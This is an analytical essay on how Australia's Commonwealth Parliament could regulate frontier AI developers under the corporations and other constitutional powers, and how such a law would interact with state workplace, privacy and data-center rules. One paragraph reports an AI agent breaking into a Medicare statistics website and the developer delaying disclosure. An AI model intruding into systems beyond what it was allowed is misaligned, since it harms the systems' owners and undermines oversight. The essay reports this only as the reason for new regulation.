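The Commonwealth Parliament could probably regulate frontier developers without the states' help, because nearly all of those developers are companies and the Constitution gives Parliament broad power over companies. The government plans to legislate in early 2027. The new law would displace little state law, since no Australian state has a statute like SB 53. The state laws it would meet mostly concern workplaces, privacy and the planning of data centers.

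### From no AI statute to a planned regulator

In December 2025 the Australian government did not intend to pass an AI statute. In a statement accompanying the *National AI Plan* (2025), ministers said established laws would remain the "foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks", according to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025). The ministers set aside A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute, due to open in early 2026.

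Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course on July 15, 2026, when the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* announced national AI standards. He created an Office of AI in his own department to write them. In August, National Cabinet, the regular meeting of the prime minister with state and territory leaders, agreed that the Commonwealth would set minimum requirements for large data centers and legislate conditions for AI training. In *Nine governments, one rulebook*, the law firm Clayton Utz found it unclear what those conditions were.

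The consultation that followed was mainly about electricity, water and land. It covered data centers of 30 megawatts or more and companies that do large-scale AI training in Australia, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). Most of it would not have applied to a developer that trained its models in Texas and sold them in Sydney.

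The government widened the plan after a security breach. On June 18 an AI agent built by OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that on November 10 Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The breach would probably not have been a critical safety incident in California, where loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone.

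The regulator could penalize companies that break these rules or refuse independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would do the checking, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* noted that the Institute had begun testing frontier systems by July, but a developer can presumably still refuse. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. One was to consider new criminal laws, perhaps including an offense for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct.

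All of this was still a plan in early December 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes a separate promise, a "digital duty of care" that would require AI companies to build in safety and address potential harm in advance.

### How far the power over companies goes

Section 51(xx) of the Constitution lets Parliament make laws about "foreign corporations, and trading or financial corporations formed within the limits of the Commonwealth". Lawyers call these constitutional corporations. The section covers foreign corporations whether or not they trade, so it covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all American companies.

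Until 2006 it was uncertain whether Parliament could regulate all of such a company's activities or only some. The Commonwealth had traditionally regulated workplaces under a narrower power over industrial disputes that crossed state borders, which was the basis for the award in *Clyde Engineering*. In December 2005 Parliament passed what became known as the Work Choices Act, which rebuilt the system mainly on the corporations power. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Litigation notes No. 14* explains that the new law directly regulated the industrial rights and duties of constitutional corporations and their employees.

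Five states and two union organizations asked the court to strike down the whole Act, and the attorneys-general of Tasmania and both mainland territories supported them (High Court of Australia, 2006). They argued that the power covered a company's dealings with outsiders, such as customers, but not with its own staff. They also argued that the older power would be pointless if Parliament could avoid its limits by regulating employers as corporations.

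They lost five to two in the High Court in *New South Wales v Commonwealth of Australia* (2006), usually called the *Work Choices* case. Williams (2006), in *Canberra unlimited?*, summarized the ruling as giving the Commonwealth power to regulate a constitutional corporation's activities, functions, relationships and business. Justices Michael Kirby and Ian Callinan dissented. Kirby thought the disputes power limited the corporations power, and Callinan feared the majority's reading would let the Commonwealth take over much of what the states do.

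After *Work Choices*, the corporations power seems to easily support an Australian version of SB 53. If Parliament can regulate how a company dismisses its employees, it can regulate how the company protects its model weights and when it must report losing control of a model. The majority also accepted that the power extends to the people through whom a company acts, including its employees, so Parliament could protect whistleblowers at these companies. The safest drafting would expressly impose each duty on "a constitutional corporation", as much of the Work Choices Act did.

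### Developers that are not companies

The corporations power does not by itself cover an individual, a partnership or an unincorporated research group. An Australian nonprofit is a harder case because the power covers it only if it is a trading or financial corporation. The Federal Court held in *Quickenden v O'Connor* (2001) that the University of Western Australia was a trading corporation because it did substantial trading alongside its teaching. But the *Work Choices* majority left the meaning of "trading" undecided. A charity that trained a large model and gave it away could argue that it does not trade.

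Few such developers exist now, but they would matter more if the law also covered people who modify a downloaded model. Parliament could then rely on three other powers.

Section 51(v) covers "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". The High Court extended it to radio in *R v Brislan* (1935), and it now supports much of Australia's internet regulation. The power would let Parliament regulate anyone who offers a model to the public online, whether or not the provider is a company. It would not easily cover a model that only its developer's staff use, and the FCC would have roughly the same problem in the United States.

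Section 51(i) covers trade with other countries and among the states. In *Murphyores v Commonwealth* (1976), the government had refused to let a company export mineral sands from Fraser Island until an inquiry reported on the environmental damage from mining. The High Court held that the government could consider the environment when using a power over trade. Parliament could probably rely on safety concerns in the same way to stop a foreign model from being sold in Australia. The US Congress can use its commerce power to regulate local business that affects the national market, but Australian judges have mostly treated trade within a state as separate from interstate trade. A model that a partnership built and sold entirely within Queensland might therefore fall outside section 51(i).

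Section 51(xxix), the external affairs power, lets Parliament carry out treaties. In the *Tasmanian Dam* case (1983), the High Court relied partly on the World Heritage Convention in letting the Commonwealth stop Tasmania from damming a wild river. An AI safety treaty could support an Australian law that applied to everyone. The Bletchley Declaration, which Australia and other countries endorsed in 2023, is only a political statement, and the Court has not settled whether international concern about a subject can support a law without a treaty.

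The external affairs power also covers conduct outside Australia. The High Court accepted this in *Polyukhovich v Commonwealth* (1991), a case about a law that let Australian courts try people for war crimes committed in Europe during the Second World War. Parliament could therefore impose duties on a laboratory in California, though enforcing them would depend on whether the laboratory had staff, assets or customers in Australia.

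Parliament can base one Act on several powers, and Australian drafters often do this. A frontier-AI law could apply to constitutional corporations, to anyone who provides a model online and to anyone who supplies one across a border. If one of these bases failed, the others would still support most of the Act.

### What the Commonwealth could not do to state governments

The High Court also limits how far Commonwealth laws may interfere with the states as governments. A 1945 Commonwealth Act stopped private banks from doing business with a state or its authorities unless the federal treasurer agreed. Parliament has an express power over banking, but the Court struck down the rule in *Melbourne Corporation v Commonwealth* (1947) because it singled out the states and restricted how they managed their own affairs.

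An AI law could easily repeat the mistake. If the Commonwealth let companies sell models to private hospitals but required its consent before a state health department could buy one, the rule would closely resemble the one for banks. A safety standard that applied to every model would be much less likely to be invalid, even though it also changed what state agencies could buy.

The Court has also held that the Commonwealth may not control whom a state employs at the senior levels of its government, or on what terms. These limits protect states in some of the same ways as the American anticommandeering rule, but they depend on how heavily a law burdens a state's ability to govern.

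### The state laws on AI

New South Wales passed Australia's first workplace-safety law aimed at AI on February 12, 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *NSW becomes first Australian state to regulate digital safety risks*. The Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". Under the Act, a business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that allocating work through such a system does not put workers' health and safety at risk.

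The new duty, in section 21A of the state's main work-safety Act, requires businesses to consider the excessive workloads, performance metrics, surveillance and discriminatory decisions that such systems can produce, according to LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*. The Act also gives union officials who hold safety entry permits more rights to inspect these systems. Before it passed, opposition parties won changes to its timing and to some of its rights and duties. Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty* noted at the time that most of it would start on dates the state government had yet to announce.

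The Act regulates businesses that use AI to manage workers. It would apply to a frontier developer with an office in Sydney only as an employer. Other state laws also apply to AI without regulating the companies that build the models.

| State law | What it does | Commonwealth law on a similar subject | How the Commonwealth law treats state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales's Digital Work Systems Act 2026 | Makes businesses control safety risks when AI allocates work | Fair Work Act 2009 | Saves state laws on workplace safety |
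| New South Wales's Workplace Surveillance Act 2005 | Requires employers to give notice before monitoring staff, including on their computers | Fair Work Act 2009 | Saves state laws on workplace surveillance |
| New South Wales's 2025 ban on sexual deepfakes | Makes it a crime to create or share them without consent | Criminal Code, as amended in 2024 | Leaves state offenses in force |
| Victoria's Privacy and Data Protection Act 2014 | Controls how state agencies handle personal information | Privacy Act 1988 | Generally does not apply to state agencies |

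In 2024 Victoria's information commissioner used the state's privacy law to order the child protection department to block ChatGPT, after a worker apparently used it to write a report for a court.

### Testing the New South Wales duty

Suppose a Sydney warehouse uses an AI system that sets each worker's hourly target so high that people skip breaks and get hurt. The state prosecutes the company under section 21A. The company replies that workloads and targets are industrial matters, which the Fair Work Act reserves to the Commonwealth.

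This argument would probably fail at the first step. The Fair Work Act displaces state industrial laws, but it lists workplace safety among the subjects that states can still regulate. The company would have to argue that section 21A is really a rule about working conditions, labelled as a safety rule. The word "discriminatory" in the state Act helps the company a little, because a biased decision is not obviously a safety risk. But a judge would probably still treat a duty to protect workers' health as a safety law.

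The saving does not prevent a direct conflict, so the company could still look for a specific Commonwealth rule that section 21A undermines. The Fair Work Act limits the ordinary week to 38 hours plus "reasonable additional hours", and risk to a worker's health is one of the factors in deciding whether extra hours are reasonable. The state rule supports that federal rule. A federal enterprise agreement containing the company's targets would not protect it either, because section 29 of the Act makes such agreements subject to state laws on the saved subjects.

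Federal law is more likely to override the inspection rights. The Fair Work Act requires a union official to hold a federal permit before using a state safety right to enter a workplace. If New South Wales let an official without that permit enter and examine the software, the two laws would conflict directly and the state permission would be invalid. An official with both the state and federal permits could still enter and examine it.

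The company might also argue that section 21A's coverage of excessive surveillance conflicts with the Privacy Act. The Privacy Act exempts most of what a private employer does with its own employees' records, and the company could argue that Parliament chose to leave employers this freedom, as in *Dickson*. Section 3 of the Privacy Act is a good answer, because it is a concurrent-operation clause for state laws on collecting or using personal information. The exemption also looks more like a subject Parliament left alone than a right for employers to watch their staff. The surveillance part of section 21A would probably survive.

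The Online Safety Act 2021 has a similar clause, but under section 235 a state law "has no effect" if it makes an internet host liable for content that the host did not know about. A state therefore could not use a new AI law to punish a cloud company for unknowingly hosting a deepfake.

The planned frontier-AI law would raise a different question, and the answer would depend on its wording. If it imposed duties on companies that build models, a judge would probably treat the warehouse's duty to its workers as a separate subject, as the High Court did with workplace safety and aviation law in *Outback Ballooning*. New South Wales would have a slightly harder case than the Northern Territory had, because section 21A names artificial intelligence, while the territory's duty was completely general. If Parliament declared the Commonwealth Act to be the complete law on "AI safety", the state duty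 would be at serious risk of being overridden, unless the Act also included a sentence saving state work-safety laws.

### Data centers and the promise to cooperate

A conflict is more likely over data centers, because the states already decide where companies may build them. National Cabinet promised that the Commonwealth law would "complement, not duplicate" state planning and approval processes. It also described the Commonwealth's rules as minimum requirements, which suggests that states may add to them.

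Like President Trump's executive order, that promise is not a law, and a state could not rely on it in court unless Parliament put it in the Act. Suppose the Act requires data centers to pay for new renewable power and backup capacity. The draft standards would let operators use batteries, pumped hydro or natural gas for the backup, according to International Business Times. If Victoria then refused to approve any data center that relied on gas, the operator could argue that the state had taken away a choice the Commonwealth gave it. Victoria would answer that the Act only set a minimum. A clause letting states impose stricter energy conditions would settle the argument before construction began.

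The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, supports a national approach in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* because one state might otherwise try to take the benefits of data centers, or avoid the costs, in ways that harm the rest of the country. This argument applies less well to safety laws, since a state that makes developers report incidents gives other states useful information at no cost to them.

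Australian governments can agree on a law in several ways before anyone sues. One is to write a model text for each parliament to enact, as they did for work safety. The resulting laws are similar but can diverge. Victoria never adopted the work safety model, and New South Wales added section 21A to its version without waiting for the others.

Alternatively, the states can refer a power to the Commonwealth under section 51(xxxvii), as they did for company law in 2001. A referral could let the Commonwealth regulate AI developers that are not corporations, and in return the states might ask for a say over later amendments. But it would not stop a state from passing its own AI law, because a state that refers a power normally keeps it too. Section 109 would still apply to any inconsistency. After *Work Choices*, the Commonwealth also has less reason to seek a referral, since it can already regulate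 almost every relevant company.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois passed frontier-AI laws because Congress had not, and each now has a statute and officials to defend. In Australia the Commonwealth is likely to act first, so a state that wanted its own frontier law would be adding to a national scheme that companies already followed. The order of the two laws makes no formal difference under section 109, and a later state law can still survive. But the order matters a good deal politically. No premier has a frontier-AI law to lose, so the states have less reason to fight over how the Commonwealth words its clause on state law.
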